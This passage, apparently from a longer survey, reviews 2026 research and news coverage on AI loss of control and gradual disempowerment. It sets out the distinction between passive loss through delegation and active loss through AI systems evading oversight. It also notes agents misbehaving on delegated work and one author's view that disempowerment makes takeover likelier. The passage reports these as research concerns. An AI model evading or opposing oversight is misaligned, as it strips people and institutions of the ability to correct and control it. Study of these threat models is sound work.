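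Some researchers were already combining the two concerns. In June 2026, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argued that most discussion of loss of control focused on hypothetical systems able to defeat all human oversight. It proposed asking instead what people and their institutions can no longer do, an approach under which people could lose control without any AI gaining it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive and active loss of control. Passive loss occurs when competition and trust lead people to delegate decisions until they can no longer oversee them, while active loss occurs when AI systems evade or oppose oversight. The passive version is very close to gradual disempowerment.

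The two can also make each other worse. An agent needs tools and time to work unsupervised before it can do much damage, and firms have ordinary commercial reasons to provide both. The October review notes that developers also give AI more freedom because a system that follows orders literally may obey harmful or badly worded ones. They let it interpret what users mean, which makes its actions harder to predict and control. Agents that misbehave while doing delegated work help explain why one of the paper's authors thought gradual disempowerment would make a takeover more likely.

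Gradual disempowerment also continued to get attention of its own. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, apparently from the autumn of 2026, covered job losses, the decline of human skills and the surrender of decisions to AI. Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, which measures the abilities of robots, told CBS that gradual disempowerment was at the very top of his list and worried him as much as engineered pandemics and more destructive cyberattacks. His opinion is not evidence of what most experts thought after the break-in. The headline suggests that CBS News still expected the idea to be new to most of its readers well over a year after the paper came out.
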